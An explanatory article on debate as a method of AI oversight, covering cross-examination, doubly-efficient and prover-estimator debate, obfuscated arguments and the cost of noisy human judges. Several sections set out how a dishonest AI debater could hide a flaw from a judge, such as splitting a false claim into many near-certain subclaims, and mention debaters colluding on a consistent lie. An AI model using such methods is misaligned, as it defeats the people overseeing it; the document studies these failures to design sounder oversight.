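Alice can also write out the whole computation at once and let Bob name a mistake. This method is called *cross-examination*. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and four co-authors, February 2026) uses it to work out how little the verifier has to read. The paper defines the *debate query complexity* of a claim *f*, DQC(*f*), as the smallest number of bits a verifier must read, from the input and the debate together, to reach the right verdict. Bits the verifier doesn't read aren't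 counted, so Alice can write as much as she likes.

The paper represents the computation as a *circuit*, a network of gates that each combine two bits into one. For example, suppose three inspectors vote on a design, and the first and third approve it. Alice falsely claims that it didn't get a majority, and writes down a value for every gate:

| Gate | Rule | True value | Alice's value |
|---|---|---|---|
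| 1 | first inspector AND second inspector | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | first inspector OR second inspector | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | third inspector AND gate 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | gate 1 OR gate 3 | 1 | 0 |

Bob names gate 3. The verifier reads Alice's value for that gate, her value for gate 2 and the third inspector's vote. Both of the gate's inputs are 1, so its value should be 1. Alice gave 0, so she loses. Her value for gate 4 is also wrong, but it follows from her other values, so Bob would have lost if he had named that gate.

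If Alice's conclusion is false, Bob can always name an error. Either some gate's value doesn't follow from its inputs, or every value does, in which case she has written out the true computation and the final gate contradicts her conclusion. If her conclusion is true, she fills in every gate correctly and Bob has no error to name.

To identify one of *s* gates, Bob needs log₂ *s* bits. The verifier reads these and then three more, which are the value of the gate and its two inputs. This gives the bound

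DQC(*f*) ≤ log₂(size) + 3,

where size is the number of gates in a circuit for *f*. The inspectors' circuit has four gates, so the verifier reads five bits, which is more than the three votes. A circuit with 2^20 gates, or about a million, needs only 23 bits. Twenty of those are Bob's pointer, and only three are about the computation itself.

The paper also gives a method that can let the verifier read fewer bits when a circuit has few layers. Starting from the final gate, the debaters take turns choosing which input to follow downwards, until they reach a bit of the original input. Alice follows inputs she says are 0, and Bob follows inputs he says are 1. The verifier reads at most one bit per layer plus the input bit the debaters reach, for a total of four bits for the inspectors.

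### Twenty bits or sixty-three

Cross-examination can also shorten the verifier's work. Suppose Alice and Bob have finished an ordinary debate, and the verifier would need a long calculation to judge it. Alice writes out every gate of that calculation, and Bob names one that is wrong. If the calculation has *n*^*k* gates for an input of *n* bits, the verifier reads only *k* log₂ *n* + 3 bits.

The paper uses this to prove that the claims a verifier can settle by reading O(log *n*) bits, meaning at most a fixed multiple of log *n*, are exactly those in **PSPACE/poly**. This class is PSPACE, except that the computer also gets a polynomially long piece of advice that can depend only on the input's length. Cross-examining the verifier proves one direction. The other direction holds because a verifier that reads *a* log₂ *n* bits has at most about *n*^*a* places where it might look. The debate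 therefore needs only polynomially many statements, and a polynomially long table can describe everything the verifier might do. That table serves as the advice.

For most claims of interest, the verifier can't read much less than this. A verifier that looks at *q* places follows a decision tree containing fewer than 2^*q* different places. If an input bit isn't in the tree, changing it doesn't change who wins the debate under perfect play. So if the right answer can depend on every one of the *n* input bits, all of them must be in the tree, and the verifier needs at least log₂ *n* looks. Choosing the places at random hardly helps, because a verifier that is allowed to be wrong a third of the time still needs at least log₂ *n* − 3 looks.

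The paper says that an input of a million bits requires "only around 20 queries", however complex the problem. But 20 is roughly log₂ of a million, which is the minimum. The number that cross-examination needs depends on the size of the circuit that Alice writes out:

| Gates for a million-bit input | Bits in Bob's pointer | Total bits read |
|---|---|---|
| 10^6 (grows like *n*) | 20 | 23 |
| 10^12 (grows like *n*²) | 40 | 43 |
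| 10^18 (grows like *n*³) | 60 | 63 |

So the number depends on the problem's complexity, but it grows very slowly. Even 63 bits is only about eight characters of text. The debaters' work is a much bigger obstacle, because at a billion gates per second Alice would need about 32 years to write out 10^18 values.

It may be very hard to find out whether the true number is closer to 20 or to 63. Suppose someone proved that a problem in NP requires at least log₂ *n* + 6 bits, which is 26 for a million-bit input. Since log₂(size) + 3 bits are always enough, any circuit for the problem would need at least 8*n* gates. When the paper came out, the best proven lower bound for a specific problem in NP was about 5*n*, so raising the minimum by just six bits would be a breakthrough in circuit complexity.

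These results count bits in a circuit that both debaters know, and the paper leaves questions to people as an open problem.

### Making honesty affordable

In the debate about primes, Bob had to know the true count for every range, which could take exponentially long to work out. Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out that under the 2018 rules, an honest AI model might have to search through every possible solution to win, which no real model could do.

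Their alternative is *doubly-efficient debate*, in which both the honest debater and the verifier work efficiently. If a computation takes *T* steps, the honest debater needs only about *T* log *T* steps. Alice writes out every step, including each question she would ask the judge and the answer she expects. Bob looks for a mistake and points it out, and the verifier checks only that step. If people always answer the same question in the same way, they need to answer only a fixed number of questions, however long the contract is. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) describes the benefit as reliable oversight of computations the verifier could not feasibly carry out.

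Human answers also vary, which gives Alice another way to cheat. If a simulation includes 100 coin tosses, she can report heads every time. Bob can't point to any one toss as impossible, even though 100 heads in a row is extremely unlikely. Irving and colleagues had left this problem open.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues solve it by having Alice state a probability at each step and letting neither side control the outcome. Suppose a researcher asks whether caffeine helps students learn, and plans to exclude studies with clear methodological flaws. Alice says there is a 3/4 chance a person would find such a flaw in one study. She and Bob then each pick a number between 0 and 1 without seeing the other's. They add the numbers and keep only the fractional part, and the study counts as flawed if the result is at most 3/4. If either picks at random, the result is random. To keep the numbers secret,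 each asks a separate copy of the other, which for a language model can mean the same model with the earlier messages removed. If Bob thinks 3/4 is wrong, he stops the debate, and the verifier asks people about that study.

The verifier needs more human answers when the conclusion is more sensitive to them. Brown-Cohen and colleagues call a computation *K-Lipschitz* if changing the probabilities of the judge's answers by at most δ changes the probability of the final result by at most *K*δ. The number of human answers needed is proportional to *K*². If *K* stays fixed, this number doesn't grow with the length of the computation, but it can still be very large. With *K* = 1, the verifier in the published protocol checks Alice's probability to within 1/600 and collects about 20 million answers. The formal version in Lean uses different constants, and a less cautious design could need fewer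 answers. But even an opinion poll with a margin of error of 1/600 would need about 260,000 answers when the true share is 3/4.

The method needs especially many answers when every step of an argument must be right. Suppose an argument has 1,000 sound steps and people approve each one 99.99% of the time. All the steps then pass about 90% of the time, but this would fall to 82% if the approval rate for each step fell to 99.98%. *K* is therefore at least 860 and *K*² about 740,000, so asking about all 1,000 steps would take fewer answers. The method saves human effort only when *K* is well below the square root of the number of steps. If the judge's answers don't vary, the simpler version needs only a fixed number of questions, even when every step must be right.

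Doubly-efficient debate also covers a smaller class of problems than PSPACE. It requires that a person could, in principle, confirm the answer by reading a polynomially long transcript. Alice can propose the plan herself, as long as she also gives a justification that a person could check in this way. But the theorem doesn't cover the prime-counting debate, which relies on an exponentially long computation that nobody writes out. It also doesn't cover an AI system that reaches its answer by reasoning that no person could follow in any reasonable length. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open whether some protocol could handle such cases while keeping the honest debater's computation manageable.

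### What debate takes for granted

Chen and colleagues object that debate requires one of the two AI systems, Alice or Bob, to be truthful. Under the formal guarantees, an honest Alice wins if the claim is true and an honest Bob wins if it is false, whatever the other does. If Alice lies and Bob says nothing, the verifier accepts the lie. This matters most after training, when Brown-Cohen and colleagues would stop asking people and trust Alice's output unless Bob objects.

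Developers would try to make the debaters honest by training them against each other. Irving and colleagues base this approach on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", and say that only experiments can establish whether the claim holds in a particular setting. Even if it does, training might go in circles. Once both debaters had learned to be honest, they might lose the ability to spot lies because they no longer met any, and one could then win by lying again. Rewarding both whenever they seem honest would be worse, because they could agree on a consistent lie.

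Chen and colleagues also doubt that the two systems would have equal abilities. If Alice is much stronger than Bob, she may be able to tell lies that he can't refute. Irving and colleagues would use two copies of the same model, but the copies may overlook the same mistakes. Doubly-efficient debate doesn't require equal abilities, since the dishonest side may have unlimited computing power. But the honest side must be able to carry out the computation and predict accurately how people would answer.

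Bob must also be able to find the flaw. He can check every gate in a circuit, but if neither debater can assess the steps of an argument, he may know that its conclusion is false without knowing which step is wrong.

Finally, the judge has to be right about the one question that decides the debate, and the debaters choose that question. If the judge gets one clause in 1,000 wrong, random checks will seldom include it, but a dishonest Bob who knows about it can point straight to it. Irving and colleagues' theorem assumes the judge never makes mistakes.

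Irving and colleagues test this assumption with a thought experiment about a proof that runs to thousands of pages. Alice claims that the first mistake is Lemma 23.8, on page 1729, and the judge knows none of the mathematics. Bob defends the lemma, and the dispute narrows to a single inference about "functors". Both sides accept that forgetful functors are unique, that left adjoints are unique, and that the free functor is the left adjoint of a forgetful functor. Alice denies that the free functor is therefore unique. Someone who has never heard of a functor can still see that the conclusion follows, and Alice can't move on to another lemma because she has already said where the first mistake is. Irving and colleagues expect this to make readers uneasy, and they ask whether someone could hide a flaw from a judge who doesn't know what the words mean.

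### Can people solve every problem in P?

In *Alignment proposals and complexity classes* (2020), the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger compares debate with other proposals by asking which problems a person could trust AI models to answer correctly. He assumes that the person can solve every problem in P and nothing harder, and that training produces models that play perfectly. In a follow-up, *Weak HCH accesses EXP*, he lists PSPACE for debate and EXP (the problems that a computer can solve in exponential time) for AI systems trained to imitate the version of HCH in which the copies exchange ordinary text.

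Debate with cross-examination reaches NEXP, where certificates may be exponentially long. In this version, Bob can question separate copies of Alice. If she claims to have a certificate that is too long to write down, he can ask different copies about different parts of it. The copies can't communicate, so they contradict each other unless they all describe the same certificate.

A commenter objected to the assumption about people. He said he could solve any satisfiability problem with fewer than ten clauses, even though satisfiability in general is probably outside P, but couldn't multiply a trillion numbers together, which is in P. Complexity classes describe how work grows with the size of a problem, while a person has a fixed amount of time and attention. If PSPACE debate requires a judge who can do any polynomial calculation, no human can judge it.

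Hubinger replied that he had assumed what the proofs needed, and that the results were something like analogies for comparing the proposals. The objection is right about people, but cross-examination makes it a weaker objection to debate. Alice can write out the trillion multiplications and Bob can point to one that is wrong, so the judge has to check only a tiny part of the calculation. Cross-examination doesn't help with a question that is hard for a person and can't be broken into easier ones. It also doesn't help if the AI's advantage comes from facts it has learned, which is why *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* does not conclude from the PSPACE theorem that debate can supervise real models.

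Another commenter argued that if PSPACE is larger than P and nobody can build machines that solve problems outside P, then nobody can build perfect debaters. A safety argument that relies on perfect play would then not apply to the models developers actually train. Hubinger agreed that such arguments don't automatically apply to real models, and said developers would need guarantees that also hold for imperfect play. Doubly-efficient debate partly addresses this problem because its honest strategy takes only polynomial time, but the honest debater still has to follow that strategy without mistakes.

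## Arguments whose flaw no one can locate

Debate works only if an honest debater can find the mistake in a false argument. Christiano and Beth Barnes, a researcher at OpenAI, tested debate with people. In *Debate update* (2020), they reported that a dishonest debater could often hide the mistake by defending a wrong answer with a long argument in which every step looked reasonable. The honest debater knew the answer was wrong, so some step had to be false, but couldn't work out which one. An *obfuscated argument* is a false argument like this, whose flaw neither the judge nor an equally able opponent can feasibly locate.

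### Debates about melting icebergs

The debaters in these experiments knew a lot of physics, and the judges were online workers who knew little. To become a judge, a worker had to get all five critical reasoning questions right and at least one easy physics problem wrong.

One question asked how melting changes the water level when floating icebergs contain something besides ice. Suppose an iceberg in fresh water contains an air bubble. A floating object pushes aside its own weight of water, and ice weighs the same after it melts, so the meltwater exactly fills the space that the iceberg took up below the surface. The level stays the same. (If the iceberg contained a lump of iron, the level would fall, because iron on the bottom pushes aside only its own volume.)

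In an interview with the podcast host Filan (2021), Barnes described how debaters first exploited this question. One used "the iceberg" to mean the ice alone in one part of the argument, and the ice plus the bubble in another. Barnes and Christiano countered this by letting the opponent ask an earlier copy of the debater what the word meant, since the copy has no information about which meaning will later help. Human debaters can't be copied, so a teammate who had seen only the earlier part of the debate answered instead. Another rule deducted a small part of a debater's score for choosing which claim to examine next. An honest debater regains these points on reaching the flaw, while a dishonest one who keeps changing the subject runs out of points.

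None of these rules stopped obfuscated arguments. A dishonest debater could argue that the water level falls by making twenty claims about the pressure on each face of the iceberg, the shape of the bubble and the volume of ice above the surface. The argument from weight shows that the conclusion is wrong, but not which claim is false. A physicist could check all twenty, but an argument with a million claims would be too long to check this way.

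Barnes and Christiano thought they could build such arguments for every physics question they were studying, but Barnes told Filan that they had not robustly shown this by experiment. They had written a number of these arguments and judged by eye that the method would work in general. They had not systematically tested whether other experts could find the flaws.

### A number that must have factors

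Barnes and Christiano's simplest example uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that is the product of two large primes. A computer can quickly show that such a number isn't prime without finding its factors. For example, if 91 were prime, dividing 2^90 by 91 would leave a remainder of 1. The actual remainder is 64, so 91 isn't prime, but the calculation doesn't reveal its factors, 7 and 13. Computers test large numbers with refined versions of this method.

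Suppose a dishonest debater claims that RSA-2048 is prime because, apart from 1 and itself, it has no factor below some number *X* and none from *X* upwards. The honest debater has run a primality test and knows that at least one of these claims is false, but can't tell which. Anyone who could reliably tell which half contains a factor could keep halving the range until they found it, and the example assumes that neither debater can factor the number. If the dishonest debater splits the range into 1,024 parts, at most two of the 1,024 claims are false. With enough splitting, each claim covers so few numbers that a judge could easily check it, but almost every claim checked would be true.

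Barnes and Christiano don't expect this particular trick to fool a judge. The honest debater could explain that a mistake in the proof behind the primality test would be fairly easy to find, while a factor would not, so failing to find a factor means little.

They also give a general recipe. The dishonest debater picks a relevant claim that has about a 50% chance of being true even if the answer is wrong, then argues that it is true and that it implies the answer. Suppose an engineer wants to defend a false claim *F*, that the bridge is safe, and picks a claim *A* about the soil that nobody can settle. The engineer asserts "*A*" and "if *A*, then *F*". Since *F* is false, exactly one of these is false: the second if *A* is true, and the first if it isn't. The engineer can then split both again, using two more uncertain claims, *B* and *C*:

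| Claim | When it is false |
|---|---|
| If *B*, then *A* | *A* is false and *B* is true |
| If "if *B*, then *A*" holds, then *A* | *A* and *B* are both false |
| If *C*, then "if *A*, then *F*" | *A* and *C* are both true |
| If the claim in the row above holds, then "if *A*, then *F*" | *A* is true and *C* is false |

Exactly one of the four is false, and if *A*, *B* and *C* are like independent coin tosses, each has a 1/4 chance of being false. Every further round doubles the number of claims and leaves exactly one false. After ten rounds there are 1,024 claims, and each is 99.9% likely to be true. Real arguments about bridges don't take this form, but the physics debaters did something similar with claims that sounded relevant.

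### Why honest and dishonest objections look alike

An honest debater responding to a flawed argument can say "some step is wrong, but I can't tell which", and a dishonest debater can say the same about a sound one. The judge might want to reject the argument in the first case, but in both cases faces a long argument, an advocate who says it is very unlikely to contain a mistake, and an opponent who insists that it does.

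Checking a few steps hardly helps. Suppose an argument has 1,000 steps, and the judge thinks it equally likely that all are sound or that exactly one is false. If the judge checks 20 steps at random, a sound argument always passes and a flawed one passes 98% of the time. If the argument passes, the judge's confidence that it is sound should rise from 50% to 50.5%.

A judge can't identify a flawed argument by its length either, because honest arguments can also be long and depend on every step. Barnes and Christiano's honest argument about the icebergs had more than 20 claims after they had finished only one branch. In other honest arguments, the debaters' largest disagreement about the probability of a claim at the bottom of the tree was about 100% against 96%. To side with the honest debater, the judge often had to be at least 99% sure of such a claim, which is difficult for someone who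 failed an easy physics quiz.

An expert may still find the argument suspicious. A reader suggested that the honest debater could start a new debate about whether the argument was obfuscated. But the expert's suspicion may be a feeling, based on having solved many physics problems, that this approach makes things messy, and a judge cannot check that.

Barnes and Christiano concluded that people can trust a large argument only if it is short enough for random checks to find a single flaw, or so robust that a false conclusion would need many flaws. If debaters have time to write out an argument of the first kind in full, they don't need an elaborate debate, because an AI model trained to imitate the judge could check every step. In complexity terms, Barnes and Christiano had hoped debate could settle problems in NEXP, but debaters limited to polynomial time would settle only those in MA, which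 is roughly NP with a checker that can use random numbers.

*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* proposed a way to expose Alice when she claims to know that no range contains a factor. Bob multiplies two primes he has chosen and asks a fresh copy of Alice about the result. If she denies that a range contains one of them, he can show that it does. But for some problems, nobody can make up a question with a known answer. The post's example is the puzzle of finding an input that makes a cryptographic hash function, which scrambles data unpredictably, produce one particular output. Producing even one solved example takes as much searching as solving the puzzle itself. Alice could also answer "I don't know" about Bob's number, and Bob would then have to show that his question was no harder than the original. Asked about this, one author replied that they didn't know how to formalise that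 kind of similarity.

### Asking for probabilities instead of a mistake

In June 2025, Brown-Cohen and Irving, in *Prover-Estimator Debate*, announced a protocol in which Bob doesn't have to find the mistake. He only states how likely each subclaim is to be true, and Alice has to show that he is wrong. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, give the current version:

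1. Alice makes a claim, and Bob states the probability that it is true. Alice earns a small reward if an answer drawn at random using Bob's probability agrees with hers.
2. Alice says whether Bob's probability is too low, too high or about right. She also splits the claim into subclaims, with an agreed rule for combining their answers.
3. Bob assigns a probability to every possible combination of answers to the subclaims.
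4. The protocol draws one combination at random using Bob's probabilities and applies the rule. Alice gains points if the result differs from Bob's earlier probability in the direction she named, and loses points if it differs in the other direction.
5. Alice picks one subclaim, and they repeat steps 2 to 4 with Bob's probability for it.
6. When a subclaim is simple enough, the judge answers it. Alice gains or loses the difference between that answer and Bob's probability, depending on whether she named the right direction.

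Bob loses whatever Alice gains. Suppose her false claim depends on ten subclaims, and both know that exactly one is false but not which. Bob gives the main claim a probability of 0%. He then says that exactly one subclaim is false and that each is equally likely to be false, which is consistent with his 0% and gives each subclaim a 90% chance of being true. Alice picks a subclaim for the judge and says that 90% is too low. She has a 90% chance of gaining 0.1 and a 10% chance of losing 0.9, so on average she gains nothing.

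If all ten subclaims are true and Alice knows it, Bob loses 0.1 by pretending to be unsure, whichever subclaim she picks. This separates the two cases that looked alike before, because Alice can gain from Bob's uncertainty only if she knows more than he does.

But with 1,000 subclaims that must all be true, Bob would need to doubt each by only 0.1%, and the doubts shrink further at each level. Small doubts about the parts would let him reject a true claim with almost no penalty. To prevent this, the protocol requires *stability*. An argument is ρ-stable at a split if the combined answer has at most a ρε chance of being wrong whenever each subanswer has at most an ε chance of being wrong. ρ equals the fractional block sensitivity, which is 4 for a majority vote with two thirds in favour and 1,000 for 1,000 steps that must all be true.

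The points at stake also grow by a factor of ρ each round, so Bob loses more from a late correction than he gained earlier. With ρ = 4 and five rounds, if Bob gives a true claim a probability of 0%, he gains 1/4,096 at the start and later loses at least 1/1,024 on average.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove two guarantees. If Alice can correctly answer every subclaim and her splits are stable, she can earn at least 1/ρ^(*d*+1) on average over *d* rounds, whatever Bob does. If she often gives wrong answers, Bob has a strategy that keeps her average reward below that amount, by a margin that grows with how often she is wrong. Only the first guarantee requires stability, so an unstable argument can cause the protocol to reject a true claim but doesn't help Alice pass off a false one.

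The first published proof defined stability incorrectly. The definition limited changes in a subclaim's probability given the other answers, when it should have limited changes in each subclaim's probability on its own. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun found and corrected the error, and the July 2026 version includes the fix.

The guarantees also hold only on average over many questions, so they don't promise the right verdict on any particular one. Bob's strategy depends on Alice's, and the bound on the computation he needs includes a factor of 2^(3*q*) for *q* subclaims, which is about a billion for ten subclaims and about 10^89 for 99. The proof shows that a good strategy for Bob exists, but it constructs one using the true answers, so training would have to find one without them. UK AISI's *Computational Complexity Theory*, a list of open research problems, says that finding this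 strategy probably takes exponential time.

Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, trained two copies of a one-billion-parameter language model to play Alice and Bob on questions about long passages. The models fell into strategies that exploited Bob's weaknesses or conveyed no information, rather than learning to be truthful. Guan and Hou blame a mismatch between the protocol's incentives and how models learn, and say that the small scale isn't the only cause. But results from a model this small are weak evidence for that, especially since Bob sometimes failed to give a valid probability.

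In the discussion of Brown-Cohen and Irving's announcement, Barnes praised the formal work but didn't think it solved her original examples. The honest physics arguments were also fragile, so the protocol would reject them along with the dishonest ones.

### Sampling a subclaim

In 2026, Li and colleagues published a simpler protocol that gives a guarantee for every individual question and makes honesty the best strategy for each side, whatever the other does. Alice splits her claim into *q* subclaims and says which are true. She loses if these answers don't combine to give her original claim. If the fractional block sensitivity of her answers is above an agreed limit ρ, Bob demonstrates this and she loses. Otherwise he picks a subclaim at random, weighted by how much the conclusion depends on each one, and Alice has to defend her answer to it in the same way. After *d* rounds the judge answers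 the last subclaim, and Alice loses if her answer differs from the judge's.

Bob doesn't need to know which subclaims are false. Suppose Alice's claim is false but her answers to the subclaims combine to support it. Correcting all her wrong answers would reverse the conclusion, so they form a sensitive block, and Bob's weights give him at least a 1/ρ chance of picking one of them. If he does, Alice has another false claim to defend, and the same reasoning applies in the next round. The chance of catching her after *d* rounds is therefore at least

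(1/ρ) × (1/ρ) × … × (1/ρ) = ρ^(−*d*).

Suppose each claim splits into 99 subclaims and is true exactly when most of them are, and Alice says two thirds of them are true. Then ρ = 4 is a high enough limit. With five levels, the tree has 99^5 leaves, or about 9.5 billion. The chance of catching a false claim in one run is at least 1/4^5, or 1/1,024. The chance of missing it in all of *N* runs is at most (1 − 1/1,024)^*N*, which falls below 5% at *N* = 3,067.

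Each run needs one human judgement. If a judgement takes a minute, 3,067 judgements take about 51 hours, while judging every leaf would take about 18,000 years. An honest Alice also saves work, because she answers only 495 subclaims per run. She never loses a run if the judge makes no mistakes, so one loss is enough to reject a claim.

The protocol doesn't reduce the work when every subclaim must be true. In that case ρ is 99, every subclaim has the same weight, and Bob's chance of reaching a single false leaf is 1 in 9.5 billion. Catching it with 95% probability would take about 28 billion runs, and so about three times as many judgements as reading every leaf once. If the limit on ρ stayed at 4, Bob would point out that the argument is too sensitive, and Alice would lose even if every step were true.

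### Why a better protocol can't help much

Li and colleagues prove that a cleverer Bob couldn't catch the lie with many fewer questions if he can learn about human judgement only by asking for answers. They treat Bob and the judge as one checker who can see the whole tree, talk to Alice without limit and choose each question after seeing the earlier answers. The proof assumes that the leaves are all different questions and that the sensitivity at every split is at least ρ.

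The construction starts with a true claim and turns it into a false one that seems almost identical. At the top split, someone can randomly choose a sensitive block, which is a set of subclaims whose reversal would reverse the main claim, so that each subclaim has at most a 1/ρ chance of being chosen. They can then do the same within each chosen subclaim, down to the leaves. Reversing the judge's answers at the chosen leaves makes the main claim false, but after *d* levels of splits, each leaf has at most a ρ^(−*d*) chance of being chosen.

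A checker who asks *m* questions therefore has at most an *m*ρ^(−*d*) chance of asking about a reversed leaf. Otherwise, everything they see is the same as when the claim was true, provided Alice keeps telling the same story. Now suppose the checker's verdict is right with probability at least 1 − ε in both cases. They must accept the true claim with probability at least 1 − ε and the false one with probability at most ε. These differ by at least 1 − 2ε, and the difference can't exceed the chance of having noticed a reversed leaf. So

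1 − 2ε ≤ *m*ρ^(−*d*), which means that *m* ≥ (1 − 2ε)ρ^*d*.

For the tree with ρ = 4 and five levels, any method needs at least 922 questions to be right 95% of the time. The protocol uses 3,067, so no other method could reduce the number of questions by more than a factor of about 3.3.

The lower bound from Li and colleagues is compatible with *Debate is efficient with your time*, in which the verifier reads only a logarithmic number of bits, because the two results count different things. If all of 9.5 billion leaves must be true, Bob needs just 34 bits to name a false one, and the judge then answers one question. But *Debate is efficient with your time* gives both debaters unlimited power and doesn't count the work Bob does to find that leaf. Li and colleagues count every time Bob or the judge consults human judgement, including when Bob predicts what a person would say.

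A real AI system may be able to make such predictions quickly. If Bob could make 1,000 accurate predictions a second, he could go through all 9.5 billion leaves in about 110 days and then ask the judge about a single one. This would save the judge's time but require an enormous amount of work from Bob. If the tree were two levels deeper, the same search would take almost 3,000 years.

The lower bound also assumes that judgement is a black box, so one answer gives no information about the others. But a physicist who knows that a floating object displaces its own weight in fluid can sometimes reject a whole branch of an argument without checking its steps. Li and colleagues leave open whether protocols could use this kind of knowledge, or Bob's ability to solve the same problems as Alice.

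### Chains of deduction and converging evidence

A chain of deductions is as unstable as an argument can be, because an error in any step can overturn the conclusion. Brown-Cohen and colleagues hope that the arguments people care about are either exact ones such as mathematical proofs, which Lean could check, or ones based on noisy evidence, which are often stable. For example, the conclusion that a drug works is stable if a comfortable majority of studies support it. Similarly, tests of a computer program can together make it likely that the program works, even if no single test is convincing. But they support only the claim that the program usually works, and one security hole is enough to make it insecure.

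Five levels of comfortable majorities are also hard to find in practice. A claim about a drug might depend on a majority of studies, but each study may be sound only if its randomisation, measurements and statistics are all right. The sensitivities at different levels multiply, so one level where every step must be right can cancel much of the reduction in sensitivity that the majority provides.

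A few fragile steps do less damage than many. UK AISI notes that most real computations have at least one fragile step, such as working out what the question means before collecting evidence. The theorems for prover-estimator debate assume that everyone already knows the answers to such steps, which UK AISI calls unrealistic. In Li and colleagues' protocol, adding one essential step to a majority with ρ = 4 raises ρ to 5. Five levels would take about 9,400 runs instead of 3,067 if every level had one essential step, and about 36 billion if every level had a hundred.

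UK AISI also asks whether people could turn unstable arguments into stable ones, as error-correcting codes do for computations. Repeating the argument isn't enough, because a majority vote among three engineers' calculations would protect against independent mistakes but make a deliberate lie harder to find by random checks. The same is true of asking several people about each contract passage.

An argument can also look more stable than it is. An AI system could support a claim with 66 papers that all analyse the same survey. Each paper might pass a check of its methods, but one problem with the survey would undermine them all. UK AISI lists how to judge whether evidence is independent as an open problem, and expects the answer to differ by field.

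Even a stable argument is useless if Alice can't answer questions about its subclaims. Barnes gave Filan the example of an AI that relies on a rule of thumb because the rule worked throughout its training. The claim that the rule worked in most past cases is stable, so a judge could test it on a random sample. But a model that learns efficiently retains the rule but not the cases, so it can't provide the rule's success rate on any particular part of the data. An engineer whose confidence comes from ten thousand older bridges may have the same problem, and the client can check a sample of those bridges only if somebody kept records.

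## What human error does to a chain of answers

Even with records to sample, the client has to read them correctly, and every procedure so far relies on correct human answers at some step. People make mistakes, and the damage depends mostly on whether those mistakes are independent.

### Mistakes that average out

Suppose an argument has 100 sound steps and a judge assesses each one correctly 95% of the time. Under the weakest-link rule, the judge accepts the argument only after approving all 100 steps. If the mistakes are independent, the chance of this is 0.95^100, or 0.6%, so the judge would reject almost every sound argument of this length.

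Adding judges greatly reduces error. If five people assess each step separately and the majority decides, the verdict is wrong on only about 0.12% of steps.

| Judges per step | Chance that a majority misjudges a step | Chance that 100 sound steps all pass |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 0.6% |
| 3 | 0.73% | 48% |
| 5 | 0.12% | 89% |
| 7 | 0.02% | 98% |

Most of these extra answers are wasted because they are about steps nobody doubted. The client could instead keep asking new people about a step until "sound" answers lead by two or "flawed" answers lead by three. A sound argument then passes 98.6% of the time and takes an average of about 222 answers, compared with 500 for five judges per step. If one step is flawed, the client catches it 99.7% of the time. For an argument of a million steps, the client would only need to raise the lead required for "flawed" from three to six, and the average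 would stay at 2.2 answers per step.

Uriel Feige, Prabhakar Raghavan, David Peleg and Eli Upfal worked out how far such savings can go in *Computing with Noisy Information* (1994). In their model, every answer has a fixed chance of being wrong, independently of the others, and the final result may be wrong with probability at most *Q*. Apart from constant factors, the number of questions needed in the worst case is:

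| Task | With reliable answers | With noisy answers |
|---|---|---|
| Decide whether all *n* steps are sound | *n* | *n* log(1/*Q*) |
| Decide whether most of *n* papers support a claim | *n* | *n* log(*n*/*Q*) |
| Find one item among *n* by halving the range | log *n* | log(*n*/*Q*) |
| Sort *n* items by comparing pairs | *n* log *n* | *n* log(*n*/*Q*) |

Noise therefore increases the work of checking a long chain of steps by only a constant factor. It adds more work to checking a majority, because the majority may be as narrow as 50 papers out of 99, and then a mistake about any one of the 50 changes the result.

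When the claimed majority is large, the client can still check a random sample. When an AI agent said that two thirds of the papers supported its claim, eleven random checks were enough to expose a lie if the judge never made mistakes. But a judge who is wrong 5% of the time has a 43% chance of wrongly rejecting at least one of eleven papers that do support the claim. The judge can instead check 26 papers and allow up to three to fail. An honest agent then passes 96% of the time, and a dishonest one less than 5% of the time.

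Random error does more harm when each check has only a small chance of finding a lie. Li and colleagues' protocol needed 3,067 runs to catch a false claim about a tree with 9.5 billion leaves, and it rejected Alice's claim after a single disagreement between her and the judge. If the judge is wrong about 5% of leaves, an honest Alice loses about 153 of those runs, and a dishonest Alice might lose only about three more. Telling the two apart by counting losses would take about 670,000 runs.

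Asking again about the disputed leaves avoids this. If people keep answering the question at each leaf until those who agree with Alice lead by one or those who disagree lead by four, about 3,600 answers are enough, because most leaves need only one answer. This works only if the next person who looks at a leaf is likely to correct an earlier mistake.

### Searching with lies

Mathematicians have also studied an answerer who makes a limited number of mistakes but can make them at any point. Alfréd Rényi described such a game in 1961, and Stanisław Ulam described it independently in his 1976 autobiography. In Ulam's version, one player thinks of a number from one to a million, and the other tries to find it by asking yes-or-no questions. Twenty questions are enough if every answer is true. Ulam asked how many questions are needed if the first player may lie once.

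Asking every question twice, and a third time if the answers disagree, takes at most 41 questions. To see how much better the questioner could do, suppose they ask *q* questions. Each number can produce *q* + 1 patterns of answers, one with no lie and one for each place where the lie could occur. Two numbers can't share a pattern, or the questioner might be unable to tell them apart, so

1,000,000 × (*q* + 1) ≤ 2^*q*.

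This fails for 24 questions, since 25 million is more than 2^24 (about 16.8 million). It holds for 25, and Andrzej Pelc proved in 1987 that 25 questions are enough. With two lies, the minimum is 29 questions.

Correcting lies takes few extra questions here because the questioner may ask about any set of numbers, so each answer bears on all the remaining candidates. In an argument, an answer about step 12 gives no information about step 13. If the judge might give up to two wrong answers, the client needs three "sound" answers about every step to be certain, since two could both be wrong. A sound argument of 100 steps therefore takes at least 300 answers.

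The answerer might also be allowed to lie a fixed fraction of the time. Joel Spencer and Peter Winkler showed in *Three Thresholds for a Liar* (1992) that a questioner can still find the number quickly if fewer than a third of the answers are lies. Above a third, no number of questions guarantees success. If the questioner has to ask every question before hearing any answers, the limit falls to a quarter.

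These results are reassuring for someone who doesn't know where a judge's mistakes will fall, but they apply to a liar with a limited number of lies, who uses one up each time the questioner repeats a question. Repetition may not expose a misunderstanding, because the person can give the same wrong answer every time.

### How many checks one person can make

The client may not have 222 people available, or even five. Zhang and colleagues model a single reviewer with limited time and attention. They require in advance that the chance of accepting a false claim be at most δ and the chance of rejecting a true one be at most γ.

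Each check has a *false-pass bound*, *q*, which is the largest chance that a false claim passes when the reviewer carries out the check correctly. The reviewer does so with probability at least *c*. In the worst case, a botched check always passes, so a false claim passes with probability at most

*q̄* = 1 − *c*(1 − *q*).

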